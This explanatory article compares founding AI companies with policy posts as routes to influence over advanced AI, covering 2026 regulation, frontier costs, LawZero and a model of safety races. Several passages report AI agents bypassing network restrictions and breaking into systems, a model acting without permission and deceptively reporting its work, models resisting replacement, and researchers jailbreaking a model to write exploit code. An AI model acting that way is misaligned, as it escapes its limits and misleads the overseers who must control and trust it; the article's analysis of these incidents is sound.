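# Founding AI companies or working in government and international bodies: two routes to influence over advanced AI

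## What can the head of an AI company decide, and what can an official decide?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and governments are still working out how closely to supervise them. People who want to change how the technology develops can found or lead an organisation that develops AI (the founding route) or take a post in a legislature, ministry, agency or international body (the policy route). Dario Amodei took the founding route when he left OpenAI and, in 2021, started Anthropic with several former colleagues. Howard Lutnick is the US commerce secretary, and in June 2026 his department forced Anthropic's newest public model offline for nearly three weeks.

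A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. That level rises as models improve, so a company that stops improving its own models can drop out of the group. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states retain power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves.

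The same fears draw people to both routes. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another fear is misuse, such as attackers using a model's skill at finding software flaws to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals, an example from the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A third is concentration of power in a company or a government. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a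 new model and denies it to the other.

A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens when they act and what would have happened otherwise, and it can be small even for someone with a senior title. A draft executive order would have given the US government 90 days to test advanced models before release. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, the investor David Sacks, who left his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026, was instrumental in holding up the draft. The order that President Trump signed in June gave the government 30 days. If Trump would otherwise have signed the draft, Sacks's influence was to cut the testing period by 60 days. But Trump was also worried that the review would stifle innovation, and if he would have shortened it anyway, Sacks had almost no counterfactual influence.

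A person is replaceable to the extent that someone else in the same post would have done much the same. A government tester is highly replaceable if she runs a standard set of tests that the next candidate would also have run, and less replaceable if she thinks of a test that nobody else would have tried.

### The posts

A founder picks the legal form, the first investors, the first staff and the stated purpose before anyone else has a claim on the company. A chief executive who arrives later inherits those choices but still allocates staff and computing power and decides which models to train and ship. Mustafa Suleyman leads Microsoft's AI division but did not found the company. His division could publish a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, but he answers to Microsoft's management and board.

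Joining a company as an employee gives narrower influence. A head of safety can shape the evidence the company uses to make decisions. A more junior researcher can argue, refuse or leave. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's tests of alignment, or whether models act as people intend, stayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

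The powers of public officials vary at least as much. Legislators write the law, but they need a majority to pass it. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi quotes Representative Lori Trahan's call for compulsory outside audits of the largest AI companies, but she has only one of the 435 votes in the House. Political appointees such as Lutnick can use the powers that existing law gives their departments for as long as the president keeps them on. Civil servants usually outlast both and do much of the technical work. In the US, some work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Civil servants' jobs are not always safe, however. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration cut the staff of CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, by a third and forced out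 nearly all its senior career officials.

Staff in an international secretariat do research, draft documents and convene meetings, but member states make the decisions. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body when it drafted its 2024 report, which found that a hundred states were not part of any of the seven most important international AI initiatives. He writes that when governments met that year to discuss the matter, they did not want an ambitious new institution and lacked the money for one. European Commission officials, by contrast, can enforce EU law against companies directly.

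### One model, from training to restriction

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows where a company decides and where a government can step in. Companies seldom describe the early stages, but OpenAI has published more about them for its model GPT-6 Astra.

An AI company's management first decides whether to train a model. It commits staff and computing power before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and it needs no permit from the US, the EU or the UK. Management can also stop training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training after the Hugging Face break-in. The company held back some larger runs for longer while it tightened security, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI set the conditions for the restart and judged for itself that it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights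 AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

A company tests its models under its own frontier safety framework, which lists the dangers it tests for and the safeguards they require. Under its framework, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Companies can also give an outside body some say over these checks. Anthropic changed its framework in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, can request external review of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

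Government testers take part by agreement. Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Government testers' findings can differ from the developer's. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, while AISI found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests differed, so both results may be right. AISI could publish its result but not make OpenAI act on it.

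Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to see. A company can use a model for its own research before releasing it to customers, and incidents can happen then. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. On 20 September, another research model reached a public chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wants mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal use because, he says, voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

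A company releasing a model decides who gets it, with what protections and at what price. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public, with smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as well, knowing that this would annoy users, and priced both models at less than half of what it had charged for their predecessor. The US government could ask for early access under a June executive order (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but the order gave it no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

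Three days after the launch, the government blocked access anyway, by another legal route. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

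Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. In its own defence, Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

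Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that, for most laboratories, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". That describes AISI and private evaluators well, but the Commerce Department stopped a model that already had users around the world. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the voluntary US system licensing in all but name. Just Security argues, however, that courts would quickly strike down a general permit system unless it rested on an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The rules are also hard to inspect. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

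The EU has written its powers into the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Britain has no equivalent law. Stage by stage, the powers in December 2026 are these:

| Stage | Who decides in the company | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chief executive and heads of research | No permit needed | No permit needed, but developers must notify the Commission of very large models | No permit needed |
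| Testing | Safety staff, under the company's own framework | CAISI and security agencies test by agreement | Developers of the largest models must evaluate them; the Commission can run its own evaluation | AISI tests by agreement |
| Internal use | Chief executive, research and safety staff | No federal approval; California requires summaries of risk assessments from large developers | The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market | No approval needed |
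| Release | Chief executive, in some cases with the board | Government can request up to 30 days' early access; Commerce can restrict foreign access | No prior approval, but the Act's duties apply | No prior approval |
| After release | The company can limit or withdraw the model | Commerce can impose export controls | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power specific to AI models |

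### A decision OpenAI took alone

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool. In internal tests it was less prone to giving up on hard work, which OpenAI calls "laziness", but it sometimes carried on without asking permission. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, including in its accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

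Neither that account nor Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, mentions a public body that asked for the decision. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It could have judged otherwise, and its decision did not stop rivals from releasing models with the same faults.

OpenAI was nevertheless under pressure. Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, and the day after the confirmation the company apologised for its models' intrusion into Australian government websites. How much either influenced the company is not public. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had planned to open its model GPT-5.6 to everyone but limited the launch to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. Altman called that "bad news", and the wider release waited until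 the administration agreed in July.

The two routes differ in what they control and in whom they bind, and the policy route itself differs between national and international posts:

| | Founding route | Policy route: national government | Policy route: international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the post controls | One company's training, safeguards, internal use and releases | Laws, export controls, testing programmes and public money | Shared standards, scientific reports and draft agreements; in the EU, enforcement of binding law |
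| Whom it binds | The company's staff and users; rivals only if they choose to follow | Companies within the country's legal reach, or a single named company | States that consent; in the EU, every developer that sells there |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | A day for an order under existing powers; often years for a new law | Often years for an agreement; less for a report |
| Durability | Until management, owners or market conditions change | Weeks or months for some orders; until repeal for a statute | Long for treaties and EU law; weak for voluntary declarations |
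| Accountability | To the board, investors, customers and courts | To voters, legislators, ministers or the president, and courts | To member states; in the EU, also to its Parliament and courts |

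## Why found an AI company to make AI safer, and can a new one still reach the frontier?

Several people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic have founded companies to build it. Their reasoning usually rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it.
2. The developers at the frontier will largely shape how it turns out.
3. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models.
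4. A careful developer will use its position better than the developers it displaces.

If these premises hold, a careful person who stays out of the industry leaves its decisions to people who will make worse ones. The argument can still work if some of the premises fail. A founder who doesn't need frontier models for safety research could still want a say in how companies train and release them, and one whose company can't influence its rivals could still want the models to study. But both reasons are weak if nobody else would have built the technology, or if the new company behaves just as its rivals do.

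### What would make each premise false

The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway would be false if research hit a technical wall, or if governments agreed to halt development and could enforce the agreement. Even a founder who cannot prevent powerful AI may affect when it arrives, though people dispute whether new companies bring it forward, and a year's delay would give safety researchers another year to work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company might prefer the change to take centuries, but has to prepare for what it expects. That reasoning treats everyone else's plans as fixed. If several developers each continue only because they expect the others to, an agreement among them could make the premise false for all of them.

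Developers at the frontier shape the technology only if they have room to choose. OpenAI was free to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but if caution put companies at a large enough competitive disadvantage, they would all make much the same decisions and it would hardly matter who led them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, thinks the pressure is severe. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the need for profit and the race they believe they are in. Developers also have less influence if governments settle the important questions, as the Commerce Department briefly did for Fable 5. And a founder has to keep spending money to stay at the frontier, or lose the influence that comes with being there.

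Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that safety research needs frontier models. First, the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Second, some safety methods work only on large models; one example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Third, researchers need to see how well those methods work as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want compelling evidence, which Anthropic expects to get only from large models.

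If smaller models failed in the same ways as large ones, universities could do most safety research. Outsiders such as Britain's AISI can also study a company's models, but they cannot decide how it trains the next one. Anthropic's founders started a company because they thought someone had to work with large models, put safety first and get the results into real systems quickly. That argument goes further than saying researchers need access to large models, and it depends on the company continuing to put safety first.

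A careful new developer changes who makes the decisions only if it takes customers, chips and researchers from a careless one; otherwise the careless company carries on as before. The new developer also has to stay careful once it has investors and rivals of its own. There is some evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

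Both companies held back, however, so these cases do not show which is more careful, and the founder's counterfactual influence depends on that difference. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must reach advanced AI first because only it will deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, and Bengio rejects the argument.

### The argument at five foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for this century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Few others were then trying to build general AI, so DeepMind had little competition. The founders' case depended on general AI being possible and on their reaching it early.

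OpenAI's founders saw Google as a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost because he had sued too late. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes many of the others. In June 2015 Altman proposed to create "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology, and its five board members would decide how to use it properly when that was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Under a draft mission statement from that December, OpenAI would work without any obligation to make money for investors.

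In these emails Altman argues that AI is inevitable and that the character of whoever builds it first matters. He does not argue that safety researchers need frontier models. He also seems to have changed his mind about inevitability. In the autumn of 2026 he told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio quotes those words against him.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders distrusted each other too. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were afraid that Musk would have absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would. According to PC Gamer, almost everyone involved was also preoccupied with Hassabis, who they thought might end up with that control.

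Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, made the need for frontier models central to their case. *Core views* appeared two years later and may simplify their original reasoning, but it is unusually frank about the risk that a company doing safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to users once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In November 2026, Anthropic had the most capable public model.

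*Core views* also describes three possible worlds, according to how hard AI turns out to be to make safe:

- In an optimistic world, existing methods are already largely sufficient. Little then depends on Anthropic, because catastrophic failures are unlikely whoever builds the models.
- In an intermediate world, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. This is where the company expects its research to matter most.
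- In a pessimistic world, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence, sound the alarm and help to direct the world's efforts towards preventing such systems.

The argument for founding a frontier developer is therefore strongest in the intermediate world. In the pessimistic world, each new model brings the danger closer, and the company helps only if it recognises that it is in that world and says so against its commercial interest. Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic world until it had good evidence otherwise. Critics can fairly ask what evidence would convince a company with large revenues that its product should not exist.

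In a later text, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. The forum user kouteiheika quotes the passage to attack it, objecting to Anthropic's work with the US military and arguing that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves. Someone who holds this view will not consider a safety-focused company an improvement merely because it tests its models well.

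Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. He presented the company as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and said that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. His argument is about which goals are safe, and it depends much less on safety research than Anthropic's does.

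Sutskever, who had worried in 2017 about Musk controlling AGI, came to distrust Altman as well. After OpenAI turned towards products, he and his team had fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. He nearly ousted Altman in November 2023, and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its website said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. SSI said it would release nothing before reaching superintelligence, a plan meant to avoid the pressures Sutskever had seen at OpenAI.

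People founded OpenAI partly out of distrust of Google and DeepMind, and then founded Anthropic, xAI and SSI partly out of distrust of OpenAI. This history counts against the premise that careful founders will use their position well. OpenAI's founders had promised to put safety first, and within nine years several of its most senior people had concluded that they could pursue safety better elsewhere. The new companies also did not displace the ones their founders distrusted, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete at the frontier today.

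### What the frontier costs in 2026

When Musk complained in 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman replied that the company needed so much capital that it had seen no alternative to taking investors' money. The sums are now far larger. The accounts Anthropic had to publish before it sold shares to the public in November 2026 show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or about $33 million a day, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The estimate covers all of the company's research, so it measures the cost of competing at the frontier, not of training one model.

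Anthropic has promised to spend much more. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the company blacked out the total in its filing and that outside estimates differ because they count different things. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential version, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch put the total at up to $807 billion by adding potential spending under other deals. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace.

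Established companies can raise money on this scale. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed its IPO prospectus, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Google had announced in the spring that it would raise $80 billion for its expansion.

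Customers matter even more than investors. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and had an operating loss of only $693 million, so its customers paid for nearly all of its research. A new company has no such income, so its investors have to pay for almost everything. It also has to wait for computing capacity. Anthropic links its recent gains to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and it says demand for Claude still exceeds the capacity it has.

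A newcomer that reaches today's level a year from now may find the established companies selling that level cheaply. In November 2026, OpenAI's lower-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the company's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported this comparison in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its index combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score.

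### Companies that have tried since 2023

xAI caught up fastest. In 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis within months, and in July 2025, two years after Musk announced the company, its model Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index. Musk brought exceptional wealth and a record of building factories quickly, so few founders could repeat this. Nor did xAI keep the lead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places with scores of up to 58, and the next model, from Google, scored 50. No xAI model scored higher than that.

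SpaceX now owns xAI, and Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* takes the figure from SpaceX's filing. Augment is an investment site with a stake in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source on Anthropic's prospects. If the figure is right, xAI, which Musk founded as an alternative to the leading developers, now receives $15 billion a year from one of them.

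Chinese companies have come close with less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, started in 2023. In January 2025 it published R1, which performed about as well in mathematics and coding as OpenAI's o1, first released four months earlier. Moonshot AI also started in 2023, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone could download and run it.

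How far the Chinese developers trail depends on the test. The best open-weight model (one whose weights are public) was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and is 12 behind on the new one. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the score on questions or answers that it keeps private, so developers cannot tune their models to that part. The earlier gap may therefore have been small partly because developers had prepared for well-known tests. But the new version also contains harder and different tasks, which may also have widened the gap.

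By mid-November the leading models had pulled further ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI was second and Google third. Anthropic, the youngest of the three, is five years old.

Investors still back new laboratories. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 founded by researchers over two years, which have raised $23 billion in total. At the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026, that sum would pay for about two years of one company's computing for training, research and internal use. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had anything on sale, and just over half had published any code.

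SSI has the most money of the safety-minded newcomers, although reports of the total range from $7 billion to $8 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia invested what it called a "substantial" sum and agreed to supply chips that should increase SSI's computing power tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Sutskever is pursuing a different line of research rather than trying to outspend Anthropic. He told associates that he had found "a different mountain to climb", and he says the research concerns overlooked aspects of how the brain works. If he is right, a small company might reach the frontier through a better idea, even if its rivals spend far more.

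Outsiders cannot yet judge whether he is. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said that the company's first language model would appear within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The press does not appear to have reported a launch since. Globes also reports speculation that the model can update its own weights while it reads a document, but SSI has not confirmed this. A launch would depart from SSI's plan to release nothing before superintelligence. Globes reports that investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for a product, which is the kind of pressure SSI was supposed to be free of.

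Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. Its first model, Inkling, came out a year later. The company trained it from scratch, but in the last phase used data generated by other developers' open models, including one of Moonshot's, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Training on other models' output helps a newcomer catch up cheaply, but it helps less with overtaking, because the newcomer is partly learning from models that already exist.

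Thinking Machines focuses on models that customers can adapt and isn't trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Its second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 in November, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. This is less than half of Fable 5.2's score, although Inkling 2 Small is the smaller model of its generation. A company at this level can succeed as a business and study safety on its own models, but by the founders' own reasoning, it has little influence over how the most capable systems turn out.

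A founder with several billion dollars can still build a respectable model in a year or two. Reaching the frontier is much harder, and no company founded since 2023 has stayed there. Someone starting in 2027 would need an unusually rich backer, government support, or a technical idea that the leading companies have missed.

### LawZero, a non-profit with another design

LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, has two of these, a different technical idea and government money, which came later. Bengio shares the other founders' fear but wants to build a different kind of system rather than build the same kind more carefully. *Introducing LawZero* cites experiments in which AI models deceived people, cheated at chess by hacking the computer, or tried to avoid being replaced. He traces the danger to agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world, and asks why developers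 should copy that part of human intelligence before they understand it.

His alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Current language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas Scientist AI would treat people's statements as observations to be explained. If a website claims that a pill cures cancer, for example, the system would consider what could have led someone to write that, including the wish to sell pills, rather than take the claim as true. When asked about any statement, it would give the probability that the statement is true, based on the other statements it has been given. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

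Bengio would first use such a system as a guardrail on other companies' AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, such as copying a file to an outside server, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. For example, if an operator tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the system estimates 1 in 50, it blocks the copy. He hopes Scientist AI will later propose hypotheses for researchers to test and serve as the basis for agents that are themselves safe.

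The plan still has some of the problems of ordinary models. The guardrail has to correctly judge unfamiliar actions by agents that may be more capable than it is, and those actions are the hardest to predict. Someone could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer, so LawZero would have to control how people use the system as well as how it works.

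In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* (2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments could press it to compromise on safety. It now depends heavily on two governments whose ministers want more from it than safety. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of jobs and domestic capacity, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, of technological sovereignty. These aims are compatible with safety for now, but they might conflict with it if a government wanted a capable national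 model sooner than LawZero thought it safe to provide one.

The more immediate worry is that LawZero will be too late. Its whole grant is roughly what Anthropic spent in one week of early 2026 on computing for training, research and internal use. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told WIRED that the consensus was that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". If that is right, LawZero has to turn a research programme into a working system faster than most laboratories have released a conventional model. Bengio writes that LawZero lacks time and people, and he does not expect governments to regulate enough in time to make up for it. He nevertheless says that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, and that he has a plan to secure billions more in funding.

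A guardrail could be useful before LawZero has a model that rivals Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because judging whether an action is dangerous may be easier than carrying it out. But frontier developers would have to adopt it, and they might refuse if it slowed their agents down or blocked too much useful work, unless a government required them to use it.

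## Does founding another AI company speed up the race?

When a founder's company reaches the frontier, or looks likely to, the companies already there may spend less on safety. They may also build powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Theorists have mostly studied the effect on safety spending, while the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly about the effect on speed.

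### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team's c is random, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
- μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, a team gains little ground by skimping on safety.
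- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who builds the AI. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

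In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely by ε to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its own safety, so the gain equals the cost:

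se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so when μ is at least ne, every team chooses s = 1.

When μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. From there, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 from winning more often and loses 0.005 from the added danger. If a third team joins, the gain is still 0.005, but each team now wins only a third of the time, so the loss falls to about 0.0033. All three teams therefore cut safety further, until s = 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

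The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the method also works when enmity differs. Suppose the newcomer does not care who wins (e = 0), while its rivals still have e = 1:

| Teams (μ = 1) | Each rival's safety | Newcomer's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Two rivals and an equally hostile newcomer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two rivals and an indifferent newcomer | 0.43 | 0.68 | 54% |
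| One rival and an indifferent newcomer | 0.82 | 1.00 | 12% |

The indifferent newcomer is more careful than its two rivals, but its precautions slow it down, so it wins only 14% of the time. The rivals also take more risks because they have one more competitor. Adding a careful founder to the race therefore raises the danger slightly, though the danger falls a lot if that founder replaces a rival instead.

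Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula for s depends only on the product of the two. Three teams with e = 0.5 face a 33% chance of disaster, a lower chance than two teams with e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. They say splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the two halves somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's work in detail when they left, and they left partly because they distrusted its leadership.

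The result also depends on what the teams know. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 75% for three. Today's developers are closer to this case because public rankings compare their AI models. A newcomer adds less danger here, but the race is already more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

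More recent work does little to settle how a newcomer affects the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) both assume two players and leave larger races to future research. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the many-team model, but to study a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful and so lower e.

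The 2013 model is also limited because it has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while the race was still under way. The model does not include dates or durations, so it cannot show whether another company brings powerful AI forward by a week or a decade. People use historical evidence to argue about that instead.

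### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in February 2019 and released it in full about nine months later. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-led the team that built GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book on the company, researchers showed an improved version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates in April 2019. He was the last of Microsoft's leaders to resist investing in OpenAI, and the demonstration persuaded him just enough for a $1 billion investment to go ahead.

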